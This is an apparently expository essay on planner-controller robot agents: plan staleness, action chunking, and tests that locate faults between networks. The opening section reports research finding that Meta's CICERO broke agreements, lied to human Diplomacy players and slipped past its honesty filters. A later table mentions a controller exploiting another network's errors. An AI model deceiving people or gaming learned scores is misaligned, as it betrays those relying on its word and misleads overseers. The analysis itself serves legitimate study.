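Meta's developers presented CICERO as largely honest. One of them, Mike Lewis, said in 2022 that its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, but that it sometimes changed its plans. Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Deception* that CICERO engaged in "premeditated deception", broke agreements and told outright lies. They found many examples of such behavior that Meta's paper had not reported.

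In one case, CICERO made an agreement with Russia, broke it by attacking, and then gave Russia an excuse. CICERO may have replanned after making the agreement, or it may have already been planning to attack. Either would fully explain the messages and moves, so only a record of CICERO's plan when it made the promise could show which happened.

Another example is harder to reconcile with Meta's account. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes a case in which CICERO promised England its support while secretly arranging with Germany to attack. If CICERO had the same plan during both conversations, the filter should have blocked the promise. But the plan might have changed between messages, or the promise might have concerned later turns that the filter didn't check. Park and colleagues say CICERO never intended to keep the promise, but the messages alone can't prove what it planned. In any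 case, the filters failed to stop a seriously misleading promise.

In a third case, CICERO mentioned having a girlfriend to a human player. This was false regardless of CICERO's planned moves, so checking the message against those moves would not detect it. A dialogue network trained on human messages could easily have produced it by imitation, without any strategic purpose, although Park and colleagues point out that it may have made the player more trusting.

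Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to lie. By that definition, a system that often benefits from promises it later breaks is deceptive, even if each promise matched its plan at the time. Their case is strong for individual messages, but selected examples don't show how often CICERO broke its promises or how much it gained by doing so. Even if Meta's account is correct, it establishes only that CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them, and players usually mean much more than that by honesty.

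*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that CICERO wins most of its games but has not mastered communication, and lists consistency between messages and actions among the skills that mastery would require. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses CICERO's reward model to flag moves proposed by other players where deception is likely. A similar check on CICERO's own promises could show which ones it would gain most by breaking, but not whether it already planned to break them.

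A builder could address the replanning problem by passing promises back to the planner. With a penalty of 0.10 for breaking a promise, the attack in the example above would score 0.28 and CICERO would keep supporting England. The planner could also be allowed to change its plan as long as the dialogue network told England before the moves were revealed. Setting the penalty is another problem of scale, because a small one would not prevent the attack, and a very large one would make CICERO keep its word to a player who had already attacked it.

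## Running networks at different speeds

CICERO could break a promise because its plan changed after it sent the message. A robot with a slow planner and a fast controller has a similar problem many times a second, because the controller nearly always follows a plan based on an earlier situation.

Making the controller wait for the planner would prevent this, but the robot would then stand still much of the time, as it did in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* before the planner became faster.

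### How old a plan gets

Suppose a cup travels along a conveyor belt at 0.4 meters a second, and the planner sends a new plan eight times a second. Each plan stays in use for 125 milliseconds, during which the cup moves 5 centimeters.

The true error is larger, because the plan is already out of date when it arrives. The planner worked from an image that the camera took before the computation began. The controller then needs time to turn the plan into an action. The greatest age of the information behind an action is

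$$A = L_p + T_p + L_c,$$

where $L_p$ is the planner's computing time, $T_p$ is the time between plans and $L_c$ is the controller's computing time. If the planner starts each run as soon as it finishes the last, $L_p$ is also 125 milliseconds. With a controller that takes 5 milliseconds, $A$ is 255 milliseconds, and the cup has moved about 10 centimeters. Delays in the camera and the motors add to this.

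Sending plans more often has limited benefit. A second copy of the planner, running half a step behind the first, would halve $T_p$ but leave $L_p$ unchanged, so the cup would still move 7.7 centimeters.

A plan in words still applies if the cup moves, but it goes out of date when the robot finishes a step. The controller may still be following "pick up the paper cup" when the cup is already in the gripper.

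### Helix and Helix 02

*Helix*, a February 2025 post by the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a planner and a controller that run in parallel. Figure calls them System 2 and System 1, after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking. Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network, System 0, for balance and coordination.

| Network | Runs per second | Weights | Main inputs | Output |
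| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 2 in Helix | 7 to 9 | 7 billion | Camera images, wrist and finger positions, the user's words | One vector |
| System 1 in Helix | 200 | 80 million | The latest vector, and newer images and positions | Targets for the upper body |
| System 1 in Helix 02 | 200 | Not published | The latest vector, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, joint positions | Targets for every joint |
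| System 0 in Helix 02 | 1,000 | 10 million | System 1's targets, joint positions, the body's motion | Motor commands |

In Helix, each network has its own graphics processor. System 2 repeatedly replaces a vector in shared memory, and System 1 reads the current vector about 25 times before the next one arrives. System 1 never waits for a new vector, and it can correct the hand's position using its own images. In Figure's example, two robots hand groceries to each other, and System 1 adjusts to the partner's movements while the goal stays the same.

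Figure trains the two networks together and lets gradients pass through the vector. During training, System 2 and System 1 receive inputs from different moments, with a gap that matches the difference in their computing times on the robot. Without this gap, System 1 would learn from fresh plans but receive old ones on the robot, which is a distribution mismatch.

A small calculation shows why the gap could help. Suppose the controller has two estimates of the cup's position. The planner's estimate has a typical error of 0.5 centimeters, and the controller's own has a typical error of 2 centimeters. If the errors are independent, the best average gives each estimate a weight in inverse proportion to its squared error. With no delay in training, the planner's estimate gets a weight of

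$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.94.$$

If the cup then moves 10 centimeters before the controller acts, the average is wrong by 9.4 centimeters. Suppose instead that training includes a delay during which cups typically move 5 centimeters in either direction. The planner's squared error rises from 0.25 to 25.25 and its weight falls to 0.14, so the same 10-centimeter movement causes an error of only 1.4 centimeters. The controller has learned to take the position from its own camera. It can learn this from the delay only if the cups move in the recordings.

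Figure's post has no comparison with and without the delay, so the size of the benefit in Helix is unknown.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains the third network, System 0, by noting that lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping changes what it can reach. System 0 runs five times for each target it receives from System 1. It learned in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It has no camera input, which makes sense because it has to react to changes in the joints within about a millisecond.

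Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run with 61 actions. However, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took. The post also doesn't specify how fast System 2 runs or whether training still includes a delay.

### From GR00T N1 to GR00T 2

Nvidia's GR00T models began with a similar pair of networks but later changed the arrangement. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a VLM that interprets the scene and the instruction, followed by a diffusion transformer that generates the movement. *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) describes the next version, in which the transformer attends to the vectors that the VLM produces for the images and the text.

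*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) gives the published speeds for GR00T N1, which has 2.2 billion weights. Its VLM runs 10 times a second, and the robot receives 120 actions a second. The transformer produces 16 actions per run, and each run takes 63.9 milliseconds, so it could run at most about 16 times a second on that hardware. The later N1.7 has 3 billion weights and can plan up to 40 actions at once.

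Nvidia announced the latest version, GR00T 2, on November 9, 2026. It is a world action model, which predicts future images as well as actions. A single diffusion transformer makes both predictions, as 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on Huxiu. A separate, higher-level reasoning model plans the task and checks the results. The faster Turbo version takes about 124 milliseconds for each prediction, so it runs about eight times a second, close to the rate of the slow network in Helix, and GR00T 2 must produce several actions per run to keep the robot moving.

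The main difference in speed is now between GR00T 2 and the model supervising it. According to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), AI agents can call GR00T 2 through a programming interface to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. In one benchmark, according to 易, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per answer when it controlled robots directly. In that time, GR00T 2 Turbo could make about 150 predictions, and the cup on the conveyor belt would travel more than 7 meters. A supervisor that slow can choose the next skill or notice a failure, but it can't control the hand's movements.

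This arrangement worked well on at least one long task. With a reasoning model above it, GR00T 2 assembled each of three kinds of toys in 97 or 98 of 100 consecutive attempts.

### A fast network inside the slow one

A small controller like the one in Helix starts without the general knowledge that a VLM gets from the web. *Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by using part of the VLM as the controller. Its language model has 7 billion weights in 32 blocks that run one after another. The whole model acts as the slow network, and the last two blocks also act as the fast network, so the fast network starts with pretrained weights.

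The slow network receives camera images and the instruction. The fast network uses vectors from one of the slow network's intermediate blocks, and reuses them over the next few steps. At every step, the fast network also receives a new image, the robot's state and a set of 3D points describing the scene. During training, the slow network receives older inputs than the fast network, much as in Helix. The training loss combines a loss for the fast network's movements with a loss for the text or action tokens that the slow network generates.

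On ten simulated tasks, this design succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for CogACT, another VLA with a model of 7 billion weights, and 55 percent for π0. It produced 21.9 actions a second when each run output one action, compared with 9.8 for CogACT and 13.8 for π0. On two real two-armed robots, it succeeded in 68 and 74 percent of trials, compared with 59 and 61 percent for π0.

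Chen and colleagues also report a rate of 117.7 actions a second with eight actions per run, or about 15 runs a second. The robot therefore receives actions more often than at the lower rate, but reacts to new images less often.

To find the best update rate, Chen and colleagues varied how often the slow network ran, from every step to once every eight steps. The agent succeeded most often with one slow run for every four fast ones. Running the slow network more often produced fresher plans but lowered the success rate. They suggest that running the networks at different rates gives the controller a richer set of observations, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The best ratio may also be specific to these tasks, such as closing a box or putting a phone on its base, because most of the objects stay still until the robot touches them. With moving objects, an old plan would probably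 reduce success more.

Chen and colleagues also tested changes to the networks themselves. Success improved as the fast network grew from one block to two, then leveled off. When they removed the loss for the slow network's own output, success fell from 69 to 62 percent. This suggests the fast network depends on useful vectors from the slow one, even though it has its own view of the scene.

### A buffer between the networks

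Fast-in-Slow runs both networks on one processor, so the fast network has to stop while the slow one runs. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoCore-FS, a system that runs the two networks in parallel and connects them through a buffer. DuoCore-FS controls the arms and torso of a robot made by Astribot.

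The slow network is a VLM with 3 billion weights that updates the buffer one to three times a second. The fast network reads the buffer 25 to 30 times a second and generates a chunk of 32 actions each time. The buffer holds two kinds of vectors. One kind encodes the user's instruction, which doesn't change during the task. The other summarizes the scene and the planned movement, and can go out of date. Because the two kinds are kept separate, the fast network always has the original instruction, even if the slow network's summary leaves something out.

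Zou and colleagues first train the slow network alone, then train both together. In the second stage, the fast network's image comes from a random number of frames after the slow network's image. They estimate the longest delay as

$$T_{\text{slow}} + \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\text{slow}}}{T_{\text{fast}}} \right\rfloor T_{\text{fast}},$$

where $T_{\text{slow}}$ and $T_{\text{fast}}$ are the times between updates. This is roughly twice the slow network's update time, as in the conveyor belt example. They chose delays of 0 to 25 frames. If the cameras record 30 frames a second, the longest delay is 0.83 seconds, which covers a slow network that updates about 2.4 times a second or faster. At one update a second, some plans in use would be older than any in training.

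They tested the system on scooping popcorn into a cup, which takes four steps. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot completed all four.

| System | Runs per second | Cup and scoop in familiar positions | Cup in new positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 12.5 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Slow network alone | 3.27 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Both networks | 32.3 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

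The higher speed made little difference with familiar positions. The gain with new positions may not come from speed either. The slow network alone picked up the cup in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for π0, but often failed at the precise steps that followed. The pair seems to combine the slow network's ability to find the cup with the fast network's precision.

Zou and colleagues didn't test different update rates or training without the random delay. Their only component test compared two ways of encoding actions as tokens. Their own method needed 36 tokens for each plan, while the FAST method, adapted to this robot, needed 81 on average and up to 205. With FAST, the slow network ran 0.95 times a second instead of 3.27. It never completed the task with FAST, mainly because it generated wrong tokens rather than because its plans were late. The comparison does show that a planner's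 speed depends on how many tokens it generates as well as on its size.

Researchers use the word "asynchronous" inconsistently for these designs. Chen and colleagues call HiRT, a 2024 design with a slow VLM and a fast controller, asynchronous because its networks run at different rates. Zou and colleagues call it synchronous because, they say, its controller still has to wait for the VLM. A builder therefore can't tell from the word alone whether a system's controller can keep running when a plan is late.

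Zou and colleagues leave tests on moving scenes to future work. One result from navigation suggests that a robot can cope with very old plans if it also has a fast network onboard. AsyncVLA, which Kadam and Parsa describe, runs a large VLA on a remote computer and a small network on the robot that adjusts the VLA's output. The system tolerates communication delays of up to 6 seconds. Among pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 85 percent of trials. The same delay would be far too long for grasping a moving cup, because the cup's position goes out of date much faster than a route to a distant goal.

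### Action chunks

A chunk is a short plan inside the controller, and it goes out of date in the same way. Kadam and Parsa trace chunks to ACT, a 2023 system for inexpensive two-armed robots. Predicting many actions at once reduces compounding errors because the controller makes fewer separate choices. When it chooses one action at a time, each small mistake puts the robot in a slightly less familiar position, where the next choice is likely to be worse.

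The controller reacts more slowly when it executes more actions per image. Suppose something changes just after the camera takes an image. The controller won't receive another image until it has executed $k$ actions, and it then takes time $L_c$ to compute a response. If each action lasts $\delta$ and the controller computes while the arm moves, the longest reaction time is $k\delta + L_c$. The table uses π0's timings of 73 milliseconds per run and 50 actions a second.

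| Actions executed before a new chunk | Longest reaction time | Movement of the cup in that time | Joins per second | Share of time spent computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.07 seconds | 43 cm | 1 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.57 seconds | 23 cm | 2 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.17 seconds | 7 cm | 10 | 73% |

Shorter chunks need more computation and create more joins. The simplest controller stops the robot at the end of each chunk to compute the next one, so the robot pauses at every join. Computing the next chunk while the current one runs removes the pause, but the robot may jerk when it switches chunks. For example, the old chunk may take the gripper around the left of a bottle and the new one around the right. Either path is safe, but switching halfway could send the gripper into the bottle.

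Kadam and Parsa describe Real-Time Chunking, a method that makes the two chunks consistent. At π0's speed, the arm executes about four more actions while the controller computes the new chunk. Those actions can't change, so the method fixes them as the start of the new chunk. The controller then fills in the other 46, using the rest of the old chunk as a guide so that the movement continues smoothly. The method works with existing diffusion and flow-matching controllers without retraining.

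A new chunk of actions that smoothly continues the old movement may be slower to correct it. If the cup has fallen over, for example, a sudden change of direction may be the right response. Gao and colleagues note that a robot that acts while it computes also needs a rule for when new observations should replace an earlier sequence of actions.

### Setting the rates

How often each network must run depends on how fast its information goes out of date. If the gripper can be off by a distance $e$ and the object moves at speed $v$, the information behind the movement can be at most $e/v$ old. With a margin of 2 centimeters and the cup moving at 0.4 meters a second, the limit is 50 milliseconds. A planner that runs eight times a second can't meet this limit, and neither can π0, which takes 73 milliseconds for a single run. If the belt slows to 0.1 meters a second, the limit rises to 200 milliseconds,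 and π0 can meet it by executing five actions at a time.

A controller could allow for the delay by aiming ahead of the cup, but it would need to know how fast the cup is moving. Most VLAs receive only the current images, according to Kadam and Parsa, and images from a single moment don't show speed. Adding an earlier image may therefore help more than a modest increase in rate.

A planner that leaves positions to the controller can run much more slowly, but it still has to detect when a step has finished or failed. If a half-second delay after each step is acceptable, $L_p + T_p$ should be under half a second.

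The builder should measure these times on the robot, from the camera to the motors, and include the slowest runs as well as the average. Training should then cover the full range of measured delays. Published speeds are a poor substitute because they come from different hardware, and some count actions while others count runs. Once the agent works, the builder can vary the ratio between the two networks, as Chen and colleagues did, but should include moving objects in the test.

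An agent acting on an old plan fails in recognizable ways. Its gripper closes behind a moving object, and misses by more when the object moves faster, but reliably grasps the same object when it is still. The arm may also briefly repeat a step it has just finished. Pauses or jerks at intervals that match the length of a chunk suggest a problem with the joins between chunks.

A builder can confirm the cause by recording when the camera took the image each plan is based on, and then delaying the plans on purpose. If an extra 100 milliseconds causes many more failures, the agent was already close to the longest delay it can tolerate. If a delay of several seconds changes nothing, the plans may contain only information that stays valid for that long, or the controller may not be using them.

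## Finding which network is at fault

An old plan causes a recognizable pattern of misses, but many failures look the same whichever network caused them. If the table-clearing robot throws away a plastic cup, the planner may have named the wrong cup, or the controller may have picked up the wrong one after a correct command. A builder can tell these causes apart by testing the networks alone, together, and with substitutes.

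### Five tests in order

1. Measure each network alone. Give the planner images and requests, and count its correct plans. Give the controller correct commands, and count the movements it completes. A low score means a fault inside that network. A high score clears the network only for inputs like those in the test.
2. Measure the whole agent and compare the result with what the separate scores predict. If the planner is right 90 percent of the time and the controller succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agent should succeed about 81 percent of the time. A much lower result suggests a mismatch.
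3. Replace one network at a time with a perfect or human substitute. A large gain means that the original network, or the form of its output, was holding the agent back. Then replace the planner and the controller together. If the agent still fails, look at the cameras, the timing and the way it decides that a step is finished.
4. Swap in a version of one network that learned without the others. If the agent gets worse although the new version does well alone, the original networks had adapted to each other, as in ORCHID's swap experiment, or the two versions encode things differently.
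5. Log what crosses each interface: the command, the time of the image behind it, the actions, the agent's verdict on each step and the true outcome. In each failed trial, look for the first error that the agent never corrected. Reading the logs comes last because it is slow, but the recording should run during every test. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash because they had each label and predicted path.

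### How small errors add up

If an agent completes each subtask with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it completes $n$ subtasks in a row with probability $p^n$. An agent that completes each subtask 95 percent of the time completes ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. To complete all ten 95 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent on each.

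A large drop in success rate from the individual parts to the whole agent doesn't prove that the networks are mismatched. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated household robot whose controller succeeded at 80 percent of single tasks, while the whole agent succeeded at only 19 percent of tasks with 2 to 15 subtasks. Seven independent subtasks, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would all succeed 21 percent of the time, so accumulated failures alone could explain much of the drop.

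*LADDER* (2026) measures success separately for tasks of each length, from 1 to 10 subgoals. Each subgoal is to move one object to a given place, and the objects stay the same size as the tasks get longer. The table covers one of the paper's three groups of simulated tasks. The last column shows results for a system with no learned controller, in which GPT-6 Astra chooses preset movements.

| Subgoals | Prediction from 85.4% per subgoal | Controller given the whole instruction | Controller with perfect subgoals and perfect success detection | GPT-6 Astra with preset movements |
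| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 73% | 28.1% | 74.5% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 6.0% | 50.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 35.4% |

Adding a second object cut the unaided controller's success from 89.6 to 28.1 percent, a far larger drop than accumulated errors would explain. The cause is probably a distribution mismatch, because the controller learned mostly from recordings of single placements and now received instructions for two.

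With perfect subgoals, the same controller matched the prediction on tasks with two subgoals but fell well below it on longer tasks, where failures were not independent. The robot used up its time retrying early subgoals, and some objects it had already placed slid off or got knocked away. Some longer tasks were also inherently harder, such as putting an object back where it had been earlier. Astra did better than the prediction because it received a new image after each movement and could correct its mistakes.

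### What a retry needs

A retry helps only if the agent detects the failure. Suppose the agent may try each subtask twice. Let $f$ be the share of failures that its success detector catches, $m$ the share of finished subtasks that it wrongly judges unfinished, and $q$ the chance that a needless second attempt ruins finished work. The chance of completing the subtask becomes

$$p(1 - mq) + (1-p)\,f\,p.$$

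The table uses $p = 0.95$. The other values are illustrative, except that 38 percent is close to a rate measured in *LADDER*.

| Success detector | One subtask | Ten subtasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, so no retries | 95.0% | 60% |
| Perfect | 99.75% | 98% |
| Catches 80% of failures, with no false alarms | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches 80% of failures, but misjudges 38% of finished subtasks, and one needless retry in ten does damage | 95.2% | 61% |

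False alarms cancel almost all the benefit in the last row, because finished subtasks are much more common than failed ones. The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but in Chen and colleagues' screw trial, repeating the command led to the same mistake.

In *LADDER*, a VLM judged from a camera image whether each subgoal was finished. Without the VLM, the agent moved on whenever the gripper opened after holding something, and lost 32.6 percent of all subgoals by leaving them too early. The VLM cut that loss to 3.4 percent, but overall success rose only from 21.7 to 25.0 percent, because fixing this cause of failure mostly exposed another. When the VLM judged a subgoal finished, it was right 88.6 percent of the time, but it recognized only 61.8 percent of the subgoals that really were finished, so the robot spent time on completed work. The robot also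 spent time retrying subgoals that the controller couldn't do, and often never started the later ones.

### Replacing one network at a time

*LADDER* also replaced the planner and the success detector with exact information from the simulator. This raised overall success from 25.0 to 29.6 percent, so with this controller, better planning and detection could add only about five points. Keeping the VLM but replacing the learned controller with preset movement routines raised success to 40.1 percent. This suggests that the controller is the main limit, although the routines also used exact distances from the simulator, which improved perception too.

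Testing with a perfect planner can't show that the interface is too narrow if the planner sends the same kind of message. A builder should therefore also let a person send richer commands, as in Chen and colleagues' first test.

Single substitutions can also miss faults that occur together. Suppose an agent has these success rates, which are invented for illustration:

| | Real controller | Perfect controller |
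| --- | --- | --- |
| Real planner | 40% | 45% |
| Perfect planner | 45% | 95% |

Replacing either network alone adds only 5 points, but replacing both adds 55. This happens when both networks fail in the same difficult scenes. A builder who only replaced one network at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) plan to use substitutes in this way. One would supply what the agent should remember, and another would perform the movements. Any failures that remain with both in place would show how much performance is lost by combining reasoning with action. So far, they have compared different sets of tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.7 percent of trials that mainly tested memory and reasoning, 39.0 percent of those that mainly tested movement, and 12.0 percent of those that required both.

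The combined tasks were also much longer, so the last figure doesn't necessarily show a failure to combine the two abilities. Their demonstrations averaged 99.6 seconds, compared with 58.5 for the memory tasks and 23.9 for the movement tasks. When Huang and colleagues traced the failures of Astra and two other systems, only 6 to 11 percent began with a failure to check an outcome or respond to it. Most trials ended earlier, with a simpler error such as a missed grasp.

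### The same controller with two planners

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares three agents. The first is a single VLA, also called Gemini Robotics 1.5, that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The other two use this VLA as the controller and add a planner, which also decides when each subtask is finished. The planner is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose VLM, in one agent and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google DeepMind optimized for reasoning about physical scenes, in the other.

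The agents attempted eight long tasks. Four used ALOHA, a two-armed robot:

- sorting trash
- returning a desk to an arrangement the agent had to remember
- packing a suitcase, including a shirt on a hanger
- putting blocks in a drawer, which took nine steps

Four used a pair of Franka arms:

- swapping a can of sardines and a yellow bottle
- moving everything from a high shelf to a table
- packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto
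- putting food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy can't eat into a basket

The trash, risotto and allergy tasks required a web search. Google DeepMind tested the agents in turn on the same robot, which limits the effect of changes in the equipment or the lighting.

The single VLA achieved at most 44 percent progress on any task, while the agent with the ER 1.5 planner often came close to 80 percent. On the more complex tasks, that agent made nearly twice as much progress as the one with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The progress score includes credit for partly finished work. In the risotto task, the mushrooms, the rice and the stock cubes were each worth a quarter of the score, and the last quarter was for doing nothing unrelated, so a robot that never moved would apparently score 25 percent.

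The advantage over the single VLA can't be credited entirely to splitting the agent, because the planner also added web search and a larger model, both of which could help with these tasks. The comparison between the two planners has fewer confounding differences, and Google DeepMind also sorted the planners' failures by cause.

| Cause of failure, as a share of subtasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
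| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning: a wrong plan or command | 25.5% | 9% |
| Success detection: a subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action: the controller didn't complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Both agents used the same controller. Google DeepMind gave it extra training for the Franka arms, but describes no difference between the versions used with each planner. Yet the controller's failures fell from 13 to 9 percent.

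The controller's real improvement was probably larger, because the better planner, ER 1.5, gave it more chances to fail. The failures from the three causes add up to the total, so each failed subtask was assigned one cause. Suppose the controller can be at fault only when the command was correct. Then, among subtasks with correct commands, it failed in 13 of every 74.5 (17 percent) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9 of every 91 (10 percent) with ER 1.5.

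Several things could explain this:

- Two commands can both be correct, but one may be closer to the wording in the controller's training data.
- A good plan may leave objects within easy reach, while an earlier mistake leaves them in an awkward position.
- A success detector that ends a subtask at the right moment lets the controller start the next one from a familiar position.
- The person labeling the failures has to decide whether a vague command was a planning error or whether the controller should have coped with it.

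Chance may also have played a part, since Google DeepMind gives no trial counts for these percentages.

The comparison supports the claim that changing the planner halved the total failure rate, but not that the controller is responsible for 9 percentage points of the remaining failures, because that number would probably change again with another planner. The planning failure rate also depends on the controller, since a controller that drops things creates situations that are harder to plan for. To separate the effects, a builder could record both planners' commands and have the controller carry them out from identical starting positions.

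### Gemini Robotics ER 2

The current version of this planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as one of three models. The second is a VLA that can control a humanoid's whole body, from its feet to its fingers. The third is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself and can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

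*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports tests with three kinds of controller: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with all three. The person is the most useful of these for finding faults. If the agent still fails with a skilled operator in control, the cause is probably the planner, its success detection or the interface. But a person may silently correct a vague command, for example by picking up the cup that the planner should have named. The operator should follow each command literally and note any that are unclear.

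Success detection is still difficult. Hansen and Xu asked ER 2 to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20 percent complete to 80–100 percent. It chose the right level 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. It did better at finding a particular moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size might not matter when the robot is putting down a cup, but it could make the cup overflow when the robot is pouring.

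*LADDER* tested ER 2 independently. ER 2 recognized 97.8 percent of unfinished subgoals but only 54.0 percent of finished ones, so it would cause many needless retries. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model, did about as well, with 96.6 and 59.4 percent. The test used single frames, but ER 2 is designed for continuous video, so it may do better on a robot. Google DeepMind also tested success detection for ER 1.5 in real time, scoring each frame using the latest answer available, and found that slow models' answers were often out of date.

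A planner can also be at fault when the controller does exactly what it was told. For example, sending a robot past a child while it carries a pan of hot oil is dangerous however well the controller moves the robot. To test for such faults, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that have to enforce safety limits on a VLA. It tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, watches the surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In a separate test, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Even so, the model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transportation, so a robot that works near people still needs protection that doesn't depend on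 the planner.

### Assigning blame from logs

Substitutions show which network limits the agent on average. To find where a particular trial went wrong, researchers can examine its logs. Most of the recent methods look for the earliest error that the agent never corrected. Wang and colleagues count an error as corrected if the agent completes the affected subtask within its next three replanning attempts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed labels for their 81 failed trials, and people checked the labels. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 sampled trials.

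Wang and colleagues attributed 21.0 percent of the failures to planning, 25.9 percent to navigation and 53.1 percent to manipulation. Many of the navigation failures occurred between modules, when the robot reached the right part of the room but stopped where its arm couldn't easily do the next step. They then left the controller's weights unchanged and added example plans, a visual memory, and routines that adjust the positions of the base and the gripper. Success rose from 19 to 47 percent in simulation and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a real robot. So the agent could improve a great deal without retraining the controller, even though over half of the failures were labeled "manipulation".

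*NovaPlan* (2026) attributes a failure in a chain of modules to the first module whose output the next one can't use. For example, if a distorted depth estimate leads to a useless object track, the failure is attributed to depth estimation. By this rule, object tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20.0 percent, followed by depth estimation at 12.9 percent.

Fixed rules can make such labels reproducible. *HumanCLAW* (2026) applies the label "target in view but not seen" if the target covers at least 100 pixels of the camera image but the VLM never reports seeing it. Similarly, when an agent fails to notice an error, *RoboQuest* calls this a wrong decision if the agent had observed the necessary evidence, and missing evidence if it hadn't.

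Rules can also assign fault to the wrong part. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives a rule for software agents that get stuck in a loop. The planner is at fault if it keeps sending the same command despite signs of failure, and the module that carries out the commands is at fault if the planner changes its approach and the results are still bad. In the screw trial, this rule would assign the fault to the planner because it repeated its command, although the fault was in the interface.

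*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests causes more directly in navigation agents. It corrects one error in a failed run and checks whether the run then succeeds. If several corrections work, it attributes the failure to the earliest error. A successful correction is stronger evidence than a label, but the method has the same weakness as replacing one network at a time. When two errors would each ruin the run, the run still fails after either one is corrected alone, so the method finds neither.

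Some errors also show up more clearly in the logs than others. Huang and colleagues found that rules alone overstated reasoning errors, because a forgotten item is easier to detect in a simulator's records than a faulty movement is in a video. They therefore added a language model as a judge and had people settle the uncertain cases. Looking only for the first error also leaves later stages untested. In a whiteboard task, 299 of 300 trials by one VLA ended before the robot had lifted the board off its stand. Starting some trials from a later stage would test the remaining steps.

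*WorldFailBench* (2026) warns that labels such as "planning failure" describe visible behavior and don't establish what happened inside the network. It labels a failure "indeterminate" when, for example, something blocks the camera's view of the decisive moment. A builder should keep such a category, because assigning every failure a named cause makes the totals look more certain than they are.

### From symptom to test

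| Symptom | Likely mismatch | Confirming test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each network does well alone, but the agent does much worse than their scores predict | The controller receives commands or starting positions unlike those in its training | Compare the planner's recorded commands with a person's, from the same starting positions |
| The planner repeats a correct command, and the controller keeps choosing the wrong object | The interface leaves out something the controller needs | Have a person send a point or a direction instead |
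| The agent does equally well without its subgoals | The controller ignores the planner, or the tasks don't need a plan | Send a subgoal that contradicts the usual movement |
| A new planner makes good plans, but the agent gets worse | The controller has adapted to the old planner | Test the controller on expert subgoals, then let it practice with the new planner |
| A new image encoder does well on its own test, but the arm's movements become useless | The two encoders arrange the same information differently | Fit a map between their vectors using matched images, and see whether control returns |
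| A probe finds the cup's position in the encoder's output, but the arm misses | The controller doesn't use the information, or can't carry out the movement | Give the controller the true position directly |
| The robot leaves steps unfinished or repeats finished ones | The success detector is wrong or late | Let a person or the simulator decide when each step is finished |
| The gripper misses by more when objects move faster | The controller acts on old information | Delay the plans on purpose and see whether the misses grow |
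| A learned score keeps rising while real performance falls | The controller exploits another network's errors | Run saved versions of the controller on the real task, and plot both scores |
| The agent waits or turns back when it has several goals | Each goal's network assumes that it will control the next action | Give one network control for a fixed time |
| The robot stops following instructions after joint training | Training the controller has damaged the backbone | Compare the backbone with a saved copy from before the training |
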